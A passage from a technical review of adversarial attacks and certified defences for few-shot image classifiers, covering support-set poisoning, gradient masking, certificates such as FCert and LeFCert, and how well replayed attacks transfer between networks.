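Here $w_c$ comes from the support images, $t_c$ is the model's representation of the class name and $\alpha_c$ sets the weight of the text. An attacker who alters only support images cannot directly change $t_c$. Suppose each prototype in the toy task were the average of its support image and a fixed text point at the image's original position. The support attack would then move the prototypes by 0.55 instead of 1.1, the boundary would end up at 1.45, and the query at 1 would still be classified correctly. This result from a toy task may not hold for real classifiers, and if a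 classifier learns $\alpha_c$ from the support set, the attacker can also influence the weight of the text.

Lai and colleagues use ASP's objective unchanged as their example of an attack on few-shot classifiers. They defend against a stronger attacker, who knows the model and the data and may replace up to $T$ support images or their labels with anything, with no limit on the change to any pixel.

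### Why the budgets do not compare

The published results don't show directly which attack is strongest, because the attackers had different budgets, and in one case the budget is unclear. Oldewage and colleagues scale pixels from −1 to 1, so the full range of brightness is 2. Their algorithm limits each change to $\epsilon$ on that scale, which for $\epsilon = 0.1$ is 5% of the range. However, they describe $\epsilon = 0.1$ as allowing a change of 10% of the range, or 0.2, which is twice as much. The table converts both readings to steps on the usual 255-step range.

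| Attack | Largest change to a pixel value, in 255ths | Support images altered |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Attack on mini-ImageNet | 8 | 1 to 10 of 25 |
| Class-targeted attack | 12, also 6 and 3 | all 5 of one class |
| FLBA | 8 | all 25 |
| ASP and swap, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 6.4 or 12.75 | 20% of each class |
| ASP and swap, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | 38 or 77 | 20% to 100% |

In the main test on a known model, ASP was allowed either smaller changes than Meta-Attack or larger changes than the class-targeted attack. In most of the tests on other models, it was allowed changes of at least 38/255. Oldewage and colleagues describe such changes as mostly imperceptible, which seems generous for 15% of the full brightness range, let alone 30%. The share of altered images matters as much as the size of the change, since the two multiply in a ProtoNet. The reliable comparisons are those within a single study,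 such as ASP against swap, where both attacks had the same budget and altered the same share of the support set.

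## What can be proved about a defence

A successful attack proves that a defence has a weakness, but a failed attack proves very little, because a different one might have succeeded. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that there is none. The defender needs a certificate to show this, which is a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a prediction. Researchers have found certificates for a few kinds of few-shot classifier, mostly against poisoned support sets.

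### Bounds from above and below

Robust accuracy under a particular attack, $R_a$, is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, $R$. Certificates supply a lower limit. Let $C$ be the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and for which a certificate holds. Then

$$C \le R \le R_a$$

Suppose a tester attacks 100 query images and 70 stay correct, while a certificate covers 35. The true robust accuracy is between 35% and 70%. A second attack might also leave 70 correct but defeat a different 30. An image that either attack defeats is not robust, so the upper limit falls to 40%. Further attacks can lower this limit but not raise it, as long as the tester keeps the earlier successes. If the tester reports only the newest attack's result, the figure may rise.

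Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on a defence's true robust accuracy, so comparing two such scores does not show which defence is better. If defence A scores 70% under PGD and defence B scores 50%, their true robust accuracies could still be 0% and 48%. A certificate for one defence can make the comparison possible. If A is certified at 60% and an attack has already reduced B to 50%, then A is more robust on those images, however weak the attack on B was.

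### A defence that rounds

The toy ProtoNet that places each image on a line shows how far an upper limit can be from the true value. This time the prototypes are at 0 and 4.2, so the boundary is at 2.1. A query of the first class is at 1, and the attacker may move it by up to 1.6, to any position from −0.6 to 2.6. The defence rounds the query's position to the nearest whole number before comparing it with the prototypes.

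If the query moves slightly, it still rounds to the same number and the loss stays the same, so the gradient is zero. PGD moves in the direction of the gradient's sign, and zero has no sign, so the query never leaves its random starting point. The attack succeeds only if that starting point already rounds to the wrong side of the boundary. Only positions from 2.5 to 2.6 do, because they round to 3, while lower positions round to 2 or less. That stretch is 0.1 long out of 3.2, so PGD succeeds about 3% of the time. A tester who ran it on many such queries would report robust accuracy of about 97%, although the true figure is 0%.

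An attacker who knows about the rounding can get round it easily. The attacker keeps the rounding when computing the prediction but ignores it when computing the gradient. If $g$ is the rounding step and $f$ the rest of the classifier, the attacker uses

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

This substitute gradient always points right, towards the other prototype. From every starting point, the query moves to 2.6, which rounds to 3 and gets the wrong label.

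Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call the general method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. It works on any step that has no useful gradient if the attacker can find a smooth function that gives similar results. For a step that makes only small changes to an image, such as removing noise, the smooth function can return the image unchanged. The substitute gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also found that the attacker usually has to keep the real defence when computing the prediction. Leaving it out of the prediction too made the attack useless against one defence and many times weaker against another. The toy task suggests why. Without the rounding, a query at 2.3 seems to have crossed the boundary, but the defended classifier rounds it to 2 and labels it correctly.

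Rounding gives a little real protection. With a budget of 1.3, an attack could move the query only to 2.3, which fools the plain ProtoNet but not the rounded one. However, rounding also makes the classifier mislabel an unaltered second-class query at 2.3. The fixed test cannot distinguish this small benefit from the much larger false one.

### Signs of a misleading gradient

This is an example of gradient masking, in which the gradients vanish or mislead even though harmful changes exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five warning signs, and the rounding defence shows three of them.

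Random search finds harmful changes that the gradient attack misses. In the toy task, 20 random restarts would raise PGD's success rate from 3% to 47%, only because the attacker tries more starting points. Restarts help less with real images, where a random start would usually need to get thousands of pixel values right at once.

An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, but here the share of harmful starting points rises only towards one half as the budget grows, because half of all starting points are to the left of the query.

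Finally, an attack that uses no gradients of the defended model does better than one that uses them. If the tester runs PGD on the ProtoNet without rounding and replays the altered query on the defended version, the query arrives at 2.6 and the attack always succeeds. The replayed attack gives the right answer, while the stock attack is wrong by 97 points. Replayed attacks are therefore worth running as a check, although they often fail for other reasons.

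The two remaining signs are that a single-step attack beats one with many steps, and that a larger budget does not make the attack more successful. Athalye and his co-authors warn that a defence may mask its gradients without showing any of the listed signs.

### Other ways a fixed attack can miss

Some defences change the image or the network at random each time they classify. A gradient computed from one random draw may then point the wrong way for most other draws. Suppose that moving a query right raises the loss in 70% of draws and lowers it in the other 30%. An attacker who uses a fresh single draw for each of 20 steps will on average take 14 steps right and 6 left, a net movement of only 8 steps. The remedy is to average the gradient over many draws before each step, so that almost all 20 steps go right:

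$$\bar{g} = \frac{\nabla_x L_1(x) + \nabla_x L_2(x) + \dots + \nabla_x L_n(x)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of draws and $L_j$ is the classifier's loss under the $j$-th draw. The method is called Expectation over Transformation. The attacker needs to know how the defence makes its random draws, but not which draw it will use to classify the altered image.

Other defences run a long inner computation, such as a search for the nearest typical image, and classify the result. Gradients through so many steps may become too small or too large to be useful. The attacker can avoid the inner computation by searching only among images that the computation would leave unchanged. A support attack on MAML can have the same gradient problem when the model takes many fine-tuning steps.

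PGD can also fail on a classifier with no added defence at all. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many failures to its usual loss, cross-entropy. The gradient of this loss is

$$(p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the classifier's score for class $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability it derives from the scores. If the classifier is almost certain of the true class $y$, every term is close to zero, and a computer may round the whole gradient to exactly zero.

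Rescaling the features can cause this in a ProtoNet. In the toy task without rounding, the squared distances from the query to the two prototypes are 1 and 10.24, a difference of 9.24, so the wrong class gets a probability of about $e^{-9.24}$, or 0.0001. If the network multiplied all its features by ten, every label would stay the same but the difference would be 924. The probability of the wrong class would then be about $10^{-401}$, which is too small for standard computer arithmetic to represent. PGD would have no gradient to follow, and the classifier would seem robust even though an attacker could change its labels as easily as before.

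Croce and Hein showed the effect on a published defence for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. At the original scale almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved little. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make the attack much stronger. Their general remedy is a loss that does not depend on the scale:

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

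where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes the top and bottom equally, so the loss stays the same. They compared losses on 43 models trained to resist attack. With the version of PGD that most often did best, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under cross-entropy and 50.47% under the new loss. The choice of loss alone therefore made a difference of more than four points on average, with no trick in the defence to explain it.

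Step size also matters, because steps that are too large jump over harmful changes and steps that are too small may never reach them. Croce and Hein's version of PGD begins with steps of twice the budget. It checks progress at intervals and halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. They combined two of these attacks with two others, one of which needs no gradients, into a standard test called AutoAttack. They recommend it as a minimum test for any new defence, not a conclusive one. By default, AutoAttack targets nine wrong classes in turn, so a tester would have to change its settings for a 5-way task, which has only four wrong classes.

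None of these improvements helps if the loss ignores part of the defence. Against a detector, the attacker can subtract $\lambda$ times the suspicion score from the loss, but the weight $\lambda$ is easy to get wrong. Suppose the detector rejects images with a suspicion above 2 and the attacker can choose among three versions of an image:

| Version | Classifier's loss | Suspicion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
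| Unchanged | 0 | 0 | correct label |
| Moderate change | 3 | 1 | wrong label, accepted |
| Large change | 10 | 5 | wrong label, rejected |

The combined loss is highest for the moderate change only if $\lambda$ is between 1.75 and 3. A smaller weight leads to the large change, which the detector rejects, and a larger one leaves the image unchanged. In both cases the attack fails even if it finds the exact maximum of its loss. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, and found that many authors had tested their defences with one. They advise against extra terms in the loss unless the attack needs them. An alternative they found effective against many detectors is to pick an ordinary image from another class and change the attacked image until its features match. Those features then look like a normal image's, so a detector that examines them has little evidence of an attack.

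A replayed attack may fail only because its images were altered to fool a different model. Suppose an attacker searches for the smallest change that makes one model mislabel a query image. That model's boundary is at 2.1, and the search stops at 2.15. A second model with its boundary at 2.3 will still label the altered image correctly. Running the attack again on the second model avoids this problem, because the search would continue past 2.3 if the budget allowed.

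### A certificate against poisoned support images

A certificate avoids all these difficulties because the designers build a classifier simple enough that they can calculate how much harm any attacker could do, without having to find the worst attack. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) does this for support attacks. Its attacker knows everything about the system and may replace up to $T$ support images, or their labels, with anything.

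FCert uses a feature network that somebody has already trained, such as CLIP, and leaves it unchanged. For each class it measures the distance from the query to each of the $K$ support images and sorts the distances from smallest to largest, $d_1 \le \dots \le d_K$. It then drops the $K'$ smallest and the $K'$ largest and averages the rest:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'} d_i$$

The query goes to the class with the smallest average.

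Suppose a class has five support images at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from the query, and FCert drops one distance at each end. It averages the remaining 2, 3 and 4 to get 3. An attacker who controls one image does most harm by replacing the nearest one with an image very far away. The distances become 2, 3, 4, 5 and some huge number. FCert drops the 2 and the huge number, and the average rises to 4. No replacement of a single image can raise it further. An ordinary average has no such limit, since one image at a distance of 1,000 would raise it from 3 to almost 203.

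In general, $T$ poisoned images can at worst shift the range of distances that FCert averages by $T$ places:

$$\overline{\rho}(T) = \frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1+T}^{K-K'+T} d_i \qquad \underline{\rho}(T) = \frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1-T}^{K-K'-T} d_i$$

The attacker wants to raise the average for the predicted class and lower it for another. If the highest possible average for the predicted class is below the lowest possible average for every other class, the label cannot change. Wang and colleagues consider an attacker who may poison $T$ images in each class, and a weaker one who may poison $T$ in total. For the weaker attacker, they check every way of dividing the $T$ images between the predicted class and another class.

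With five images per class, FCert normally drops the two smallest and two largest distances in each class and uses only the middle one. The certificate for two poisoned images in every class then holds if the query is closer to all five images of its own class than to any image of another class. FCert therefore needs a good feature network, since a poor one would rarely separate the classes so cleanly.

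The guarantee ends when the attacker controls half of a class's support images, because $K'$ cannot exceed $(K-1)/2$. FCert can tolerate at most two poisoned images out of five, or four out of ten. It can guarantee nothing with one or two support images per class, so it does not cover the one-shot tasks that are common in few-shot learning research.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the guarantee is as strong as it can be. If it covers up to $T^*$ poisoned images for a query, some attack with $T^*+1$ images changes the label or at least produces a tie. So, apart from ties, FCert's certified accuracy equals its true robust accuracy against an attacker who can choose new poisoned images for each query. The worst case is usually impossible to calculate, but FCert's designers chose a classifier that makes it easy.

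### What the tests of FCert found

Wang and colleagues tested FCert with CLIP and with DINOv2, a network that Meta trained on images alone. They used CIFAR-FS, CUB (the collection of bird photographs) and tieredImageNet, a larger dataset similar to mini-ImageNet. Each result for 5-way tasks is based on 100 query images. They report that FCert was about as accurate as ProtoNet and a fitted last layer when the support set was not poisoned, and took about as much computing time.

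They also attacked the two ordinary classifiers by altering support images of a wrong class until their features resembled those of the query. When the attacker may poison every class, the attack also moves the features of right-class images away from those of the query. FCert's certified accuracy was higher than either ordinary classifier's accuracy under this attack. This ranking is fair because a better attack could only have lowered the ordinary classifiers' scores.

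One test measured FCert's accuracy under attack on CUB tasks with 15 classes and 15 support images per class. FCert was set to drop the five smallest and five largest distances, so the certificate could cover at most five poisoned images per class. Accuracy was 98.0% with no poisoned images, 94.0% with four in each class, 53.6% with six and 0% with eight. The certificate no longer applied at six, and the 53.6% is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because a different attack might lower it further.

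Older certificates, such as Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), rely on voting. DPA divides the support set into separate groups, trains a classifier on each and has them vote, so each poisoned image can change at most one vote. In a few-shot task, however, each classifier learns from about one image per class and is not very accurate. Wang and colleagues say FCert consistently beat DPA, but its advantage was smaller in later tests by Lai and colleagues. In those tests, with three of 50 images poisoned, certified accuracy was 72% for FCert and 60% for DPA on CIFAR-FS, 70% and 66% on tieredImageNet, and 66% for both on CUB.

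### Adding the names of the classes

Lai and colleagues extended FCert to classifiers that also use the names of the classes. The names give the classifier some information that a support attack cannot alter. Their method, LeFCert, adds a second term to the score of each class:

$$s_c = \sum_{i=M+1}^{K-M} p_i + \frac{\lambda}{K-2M}\Big(\sum_{i=M+1}^{K-M} q_i\Big)\, d(h(x), t_c)$$

The $p_i$ are the sorted distances from the query to the support images, the $q_i$ are the sorted distances from the support images to the class name, and $d(h(x), t_c)$ is the distance from the query to the class name. The predicted class is the one with the lowest score. LeFCert drops the $M$ smallest and $M$ largest values from each list, because a poisoned image could otherwise change the weight of the text. When $\lambda = 0$, LeFCert is the same as FCert.

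Lai and colleagues say that the text should count for more when the support images lie close to the class name. The formula seems to do the opposite, since close images make the $q_i$ small and so reduce the weight of the text. This does not affect the proof, which depends only on the largest and smallest values the score can take. The proof probably understates how robust LeFCert is, because it assumes that the attacker can do the most harm to both lists at once, although the images nearest the query may not be the ones nearest the class name.

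The table shows accuracy, in per cent, for CLIP on 5-way tasks with ten support images per class. The column for no poisoned images gives ordinary accuracy, and each of the others gives certified accuracy for a given total number of poisoned images among the 50 support images.

| Dataset | Method | 0 poisoned | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | FCert | 88 | 84 | 72 | 0 |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert | 98 | 98 | 96 | 0 |
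| tieredImageNet | FCert | 92 | 88 | 70 | 0 |
| tieredImageNet | LeFCert | 98 | 96 | 92 | 0 |
| CUB | FCert | 96 | 88 | 66 | 0 |
| CUB | LeFCert | 96 | 94 | 84 | 0 |

The text clearly helps. Each figure comes from only 50 queries, so one query changes it by two points and small differences mean little, but a gap of 18 to 24 points with three poisoned images is hard to attribute to chance. With five poisoned images, every score falls to zero because the attacker could put all five in one class and control half of it.

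LeFCert was at least as accurate as FCert on clean support sets. However, Lai and colleagues compared it only with other certified methods, not with an ordinary classifier that uses class names, so their results do not show that the guarantee comes without a loss of accuracy. They also did not attack LeFCert systematically. They show one example, in which six poisoned images make an ordinary classifier label a Great Dane as a beetle, while LeFCert labels it correctly.

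A variant called LeFCert-C assumes the attacker must poison the support set once for all queries. FCert's guarantee treats each query separately, as if the attacker could choose new poisoned images every time, but images placed in one class to defeat one query may have no effect on another. In a separate test on a single tieredImageNet task with four poisoned images, the certified accuracy was 49% for FCert, 71% for LeFCert and 85% for LeFCert-C.

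Another variant, LeFCert-L, limits the size of the change to each poisoned image. It uses a result from Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, who extended a method called randomized smoothing to few-shot classifiers. The classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages their features. If $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and the features have length 1, a change of Euclidean length $r$ can move the averaged features by at most

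$$r\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}$$

With the settings of Lai and colleagues, $r = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, this is about 0.08. Because each poisoned image can do only limited harm, the guarantee can cover more than half of a class. On tieredImageNet, certified accuracy with seven poisoned images was 8%, or 48% if a second network first removed some of the noise. The noise lowered ordinary accuracy from 98% to 84%, and noise removal brought it back to 96%. But it also raised the computing time for ten tasks from 51 seconds to about an hour. On CIFAR-FS, noise removal reduced ordinary accuracy from 76% to 68%.

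LeFCert-L permits only extremely small changes. A tieredImageNet photograph at 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of about 12, which is about 120 times the limit. Its guarantee therefore does not cover support attacks such as ASP and Meta-Attack at their usual budgets. FCert and the basic LeFCert cover these attacks at any budget, as long as the attacker alters few enough images.

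### What these guarantees leave out

FCert's guarantee covers an attacker who alters one support image in five in each class, as Oldewage and colleagues did in their main test on a known model, but not one who alters all of them. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker may be unable to poison a small support set if the user collects it from a trusted source, and one concern in the paper's peer review was that the threat might not be common or realistic.

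The guarantee assumes that no one has tampered with the feature network's original training. If someone has, the distances may be wrong, and dropping the extreme ones will not help. Wang and colleagues assume that users get the network from a trusted company. They argue that the known attacks on such networks affect only a few chosen images or require control of the whole training set.

The guarantee also assumes that the query image is unaltered. A query attack changes the distances to all the support images at once, so a small change to the query can change a label that FCert guarantees against two poisoned images in every class. The guarantee does not cover backdoors such as FLBA, both because the attacker alters every support image and because the attacker puts a patch on the query. Wang and colleagues leave both kinds of attack to future work.

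Each certificate applies only to a particular way of classifying. FCert's proof depends on dropping extreme distances, so it does not cover MAML, an adversarially trained R2-D2 or a ProtoNet with a detector. Evidence about those defences still has to come from attacks.

No method published in 2026 seems to extend these few-shot certificates directly, but several address related problems. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) offers guarantees for the features of CLIP and two similar networks when an attacker changes the input image, a case FCert leaves out. Its tests covered ordinary ImageNet classification, not few-shot tasks, and included white-box attacks on the features as well as certificates. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* (2026) concerns backdoors in general, and *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*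 (2026) concerns text-generating models.

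## Experiments that replay an attack on another model or task

Most defended few-shot classifiers have no certificate of robustness, so testers have to evaluate them by attacking them. The easiest attack is to reuse images that were altered for an earlier test. If these images don't fool the classifier, either it resists such changes or the attacker designed them for another model or task, and testers can't tell which from the score alone.

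To find out, a tester needs two runs on the same classifier with the same perturbation budget. Write $R_{A\to B}$ for the accuracy of network B on images made on network A, and $R_{B\to B}$ for its accuracy under an attack made afresh on B. The difference

$$G = R_{A\to B}(\epsilon) - R_{B\to B}(\epsilon)$$

is the amount by which the replay overstates B's robustness, compared with the fresh attack. It is a minimum, since a better fresh attack might lower the second term further. Few experiments on few-shot classifiers include both runs.

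Some loss of strength is to be expected. For small changes, a network's loss is roughly a straight-line function of the pixels. Let $g^A$ and $g^B$ be the gradients on the two networks. A sign step on A makes the change $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g^A)$, which raises the loss on B by about

$$\epsilon\sum_j g^B_j\,\mathrm{sign}(g^A_j) = (2p-1)\,\epsilon\sum_j |g^B_j|$$

$p$ is the share of pixel values on which the two gradients have the same sign, and the equality assumes that the entries of $g^B$ have equal magnitude. A fresh attack on B would achieve the whole sum. If the gradients agree on 60% of the values, the replayed change has a fifth of that effect, and the attacker would need five times the budget to match the fresh attack. If they agree on 50%, the change has no more effect than random noise. The same reasoning applies when an attacker reuses a change on another photograph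 or task, because the gradient differs there too.

### New queries in the same task

The mildest form of reuse keeps the network and the poisoned support set and changes only the queries. Oldewage and colleagues tested this with ASP, an attack that optimises all the altered support images together against a seed query set. They attacked Simple CNAPS on ten image collections, most of them from Meta-Dataset, a benchmark whose tasks vary in the number of classes and images. The attacker knew the network, altered a fifth of the support images in every class and had a budget of 0.05 on the paper's scale. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the ten collections.

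| Images | Clean | ASP, seed queries | ASP, new queries | Swap, new queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 52.2 | 1.5 | 14.8 | 42.8 |
| Aircraft | 78.5 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 65.3 |
| CUB birds | 71.4 | 1.8 | 8.9 | 50.6 |
| Quick Draw sketches | 74.1 | 32.8 | 41.3 | 57.7 |
| MNIST digits | 90.3 | 58.8 | 68.9 | 85.8 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 53.5 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 25.0 |

ASP does overfit its seed queries, by 13 points on ImageNet, but most of the damage carries over to queries the attacker never saw.

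The swap attack, which puts altered query images into the support set, was weaker than ASP on all ten collections, by 12 points (traffic signs) to 58 points (aircraft). Both attacks used the same network, budget and share of altered images, so this is the cleanest comparison in the paper. A tester who tried only the swap attack on ImageNet would have reported an accuracy of 42.8% under poisoning, 28 points higher than under ASP. Simple CNAPS had no defence, however, so the gap shows how much damage a badly aimed attack can fail to reveal in an ordinary model, but not how much more an attack designed against a particular defence would reveal.

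### The same network, new tasks

Tan and colleagues tested how well their class-targeted attack, which resamples the other classes at every step, transfers to new tasks. The other classes, their support images and all the queries were new. For the target class, they either reused the five altered support images or added the stored perturbations to new photographs.

The stored images still worked in new tasks, with a success rate that Tan and colleagues describe as exceptionally high, on all three classifiers they tried and on both mini-ImageNet and CUB. The stored patterns did less damage on new photographs, and their effect varied more from class to class, though Tan and colleagues note in their first study that some classes were still very vulnerable. Reducing the budget from 12/255 to 6/255 or 3/255 made little difference to the stored images but noticeably weakened the stored patterns.

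They report these success rates only as bar charts, so it is hard to tell how large the differences are. The measure also overstates the attack's effect, because it counts every target-class query that gets a wrong label, including those the classifier would have got wrong anyway. Their ProtoNet was right 66.2% of the time on clean mini-ImageNet tasks, so an attack that did nothing would have had a success rate of about a third. For the Cross-Attention Network on CUB, which scored 89.0%, it would have been about 11%. These figures are averages over all test classes, and the rates for the attacked classes may differ.

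The stored images' success in new tasks is less surprising than it looks, because those tasks were drawn in the same way as the ones PGD used at each step. ASP images made for one fixed set of classes might do much worse in new tasks. Tan and colleagues' second attack, which searches for the smallest change that works, transferred less well than PGD, probably because its images only just cross a decision boundary.

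When the attacker altered only one support image of the class and left four clean, the attack succeeded less often in new tasks. Tan and colleagues tested this only on the Cross-Attention Network. The drop is consistent with averaging, in which clean images dilute the effect of altered ones.

### A different feature network

Moving an attack to another network is harder. Oldewage and colleagues made ASP and swap images on Simple CNAPS and replayed them on two variants of it, using CIFAR-100 tasks. One variant used the same network with its rescaling switched off, so the support set no longer changed how the network computed features. The other used another ResNet18, trained on the same data under similar conditions, also without rescaling.

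The three models differ in clean accuracy, so a fair comparison uses the relative drop, $(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{attack}})/a_{\text{clean}}$. The attack budget here was 0.3, six times that of the main test. All figures are percentages.

| Support images altered | Network tested | Clean | ASP | Swap | Drop, ASP | Drop, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Source of the attack | 54.2 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 94 | 91 |
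| All | Same, rescaling off | 50.2 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 91 | 92 |
| All | Second network | 39.1 | 10.2 | 9.0 | 74 | 77 |
| Half | Source of the attack | 54.5 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 93 | 88 |
| Half | Same, rescaling off | 50.5 | 32.7 | 28.2 | 35 | 44 |
| Half | Second network | 40.1 | 28.9 | 29.9 | 28 | 25 |

The altered images worked nearly as well on the other networks as on the source network when they made up the whole support set. When they made up only half of it, they lost most of their effect on the other networks but remained just as effective on the source network.

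The toy ProtoNet suggests how these two weaknesses combine. Its boundary is at 2 and the query is at 1, so the attacker has to move the boundary left by more than 1. Suppose an attack on the source network can move it by 3 when every support image is altered. Altering half the images moves it by 1.5, which is still enough. If replayed changes have half the effect, replaying them with every image altered also moves it by 1.5. But replaying them with half the images altered moves it by only 0.75, and the query is still classified correctly. Altering fewer images doesn't change the result on the source network, because the full attack moves the boundary further than necessary there, but it does change the result when the replay halves that movement.

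The table does not show that the second network is more robust than the first, because it has no row for an attack made afresh on the second network. Such an attack might have reduced that network's accuracy to 3.6% too. A tester who regarded the second network as a defended version of the first would have seen accuracy rise from 3.6% to 28.9% under what looks like the same attack, and might have mistaken retraining with a different random start for a defence.

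This experiment is also not the best one for comparing the two attacks, because the budget was so large that both had already brought the source network's accuracy close to zero. A further test on ImageNet, with the first network as the source and its rescaling off, produced a larger gap between them.

| Budget | Network tested | Clean | ASP | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Source of the attack | 52.1 | 20.1 | 46.3 |
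| 0.3 | Same, rescaling on | 55.8 | 31.5 | 28.7 |
| 0.3 | Second network | 43.6 | 36.1 | 32.2 |
| 0.1 | Source of the attack | 54.1 | 16.0 | 50.9 |
| 0.1 | Same, rescaling on | 58.1 | 46.2 | 41.1 |
| 0.1 | Second network | 45.7 | 41.8 | 35.7 |

Oldewage and colleagues conclude that ASP transfers no better than the swap attack, but on these figures it transfers worse. Swap left accuracy 3 to 6 points lower than ASP did in all four replays, and the 95% confidence intervals were at most 0.8 points either way. The two attacks rank in the opposite order on the source network, so a tester who replayed both to find the stronger one would have picked swap, which hardly affects that network.

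Two results in this table are odd. The swap attack did far more harm to the other networks than to the one it was made on, where it lowered accuracy by only 6 points at the larger budget. In the toy task, swapped images had no effect because their shifts cancelled exactly. My guess is that the shifts don't cancel on another network, but Oldewage and colleagues offer no explanation. ASP also left the source network with higher accuracy at the larger budget (20.1%) than at the smaller one (16.0%). Any change allowed under a budget of 0.1 is also allowed under 0.3, so the strongest possible attack can't be weaker at the larger budget. The two rows come from different samples of tasks, which might explain the difference, but more likely PGD failed to find the worst changes at the larger budget, in which case even the attack on a known network overstated robustness.

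The main ImageNet test partly makes up for the missing control. In it, ASP ran directly on Simple CNAPS with its rescaling on, apparently the same network as in the middle rows above. With a budget of 0.05 and a fifth of the images altered, it cut accuracy by 72% in relative terms, to 14.8%. The replay cut accuracy by only 20%, to 46.2%, with twice that budget, and by 44%, to 31.5%, with six times that budget. A tester who had only the replayed images would therefore have overstated this network's robustness by roughly 30 points at a budget of 0.1. This estimate is rough because the tasks differed and Oldewage and colleagues do not state what share of the support set they altered in the replay. But they altered at least a fifth in all the other replays, so a smaller share is unlikely to explain the replay's weaker effect.

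### Attempts to make ASP carry over

Oldewage and colleagues considered two explanations for the poor transfer. The two networks may place class boundaries differently, or the attack may overfit the source network and the particular support set. They tried one remedy for the first problem and three for the second, mostly on CIFAR-100 with half the support set altered.

To correct for mismatched boundaries, the attacker relabels the support images before building the attack. The attacker runs the clean images through the network under attack and gives the source network the predicted labels in place of the true ones. If the network under attack labels a wolf as a dog, the source network learns to do the same, which moves its boundaries closer to those of the network under attack. With relabelling, the replayed ASP attack reduced accuracy on the network under attack from 43.9% to 19.2%, a relative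 drop of 56%, compared with 28% without relabelling. For the swap attack, relabelling increased the relative drop from 25% to 51%.

This was the only remedy that clearly worked, and the only one that uses information about the network under attack. The attacker still makes the images on a different network, and needs only the target network's answers, not its weights. Anyone can collect those answers from a classifier offered as an online service.

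Oldewage and colleagues first tried to counter overfitting by giving ASP a "hot start". They spent half the steps on an ordinary query attack and the rest on ASP, hoping to produce changes more like those of the swap attack. In the ImageNet replays, accuracy was slightly higher than with plain ASP, so the hot start weakened the attack.

They also varied the clean support images while building the attack, so that the altered images would not depend on particular clean ones. With half the support set altered, the relative drop in accuracy on the second network was 27%, the same as before within the margin of error. With a fifth altered, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 32.4% on the source network, but only from 55.1% to 51.7% on the second. Lai and colleagues say that ASP greatly reduces accuracy even when the attacker poisons a small fraction of the support set, which is true for a network the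 attacker knows but not for this replay.

The last remedy was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the source network's rescaling during the attack. It raised the relative drop from 28% to 31% at best, a difference within the uncertainty of the test. The dropout rates were only 0.5% to 2%, so higher rates might have had a larger effect.

These results favour mismatch as the explanation, but the evidence is limited to one experiment per remedy. Earlier research on poisoning also supports it. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of attacks on training data, cites work in which poisoning transferred better when the source model matched the target model's complexity. It also cites an attack that weakened when the attacker had limited knowledge of the features. Both networks Oldewage and colleagues used were ResNet18s trained on the same data, so similar size and training did not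 ensure that the attack transferred well.

The survey describes another remedy, building the poisoned images against several networks at once. Oldewage and colleagues did not try this with ASP.

### Replayed query attacks

Images made to fool a finished classifier seem to transfer better than poisoned support sets. Goldblum and colleagues altered query images to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-12, then replayed them on three versions of R2-D2. The first had no defence. The second used features from ordinary adversarial training on all the training classes at once, with R2-D2's last layer fitted on top for each task. The third used adversarial querying, which attacks the query images within each practice task. The table shows accuracy in per cent on 5-way 5-shot CIFAR-FS tasks.

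| Version of R2-D2 | Clean | Replayed images | PGD run directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 53.26 | 42.02 | 33.33 |
| Adversarial querying | 69.25 | 59.68 | 44.80 |

This experiment includes both runs needed to calculate $G$. The replay did not overstate the undefended classifier's robustness, but it overstated the second version's by about 9 points and the third's by about 15.

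The direct attack used 20 steps and the replay used 7, but this difference is probably not the main reason for these gaps. Goldblum and colleagues give a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. If the 7-step attack used the same step size, it could move a pixel value by up to 14/255, more than enough to get from the original value to the edge of the budget. Further steps could only refine the direction. A direct attack with 7 steps or a replay with 20 would have shown how much the number of steps matters.

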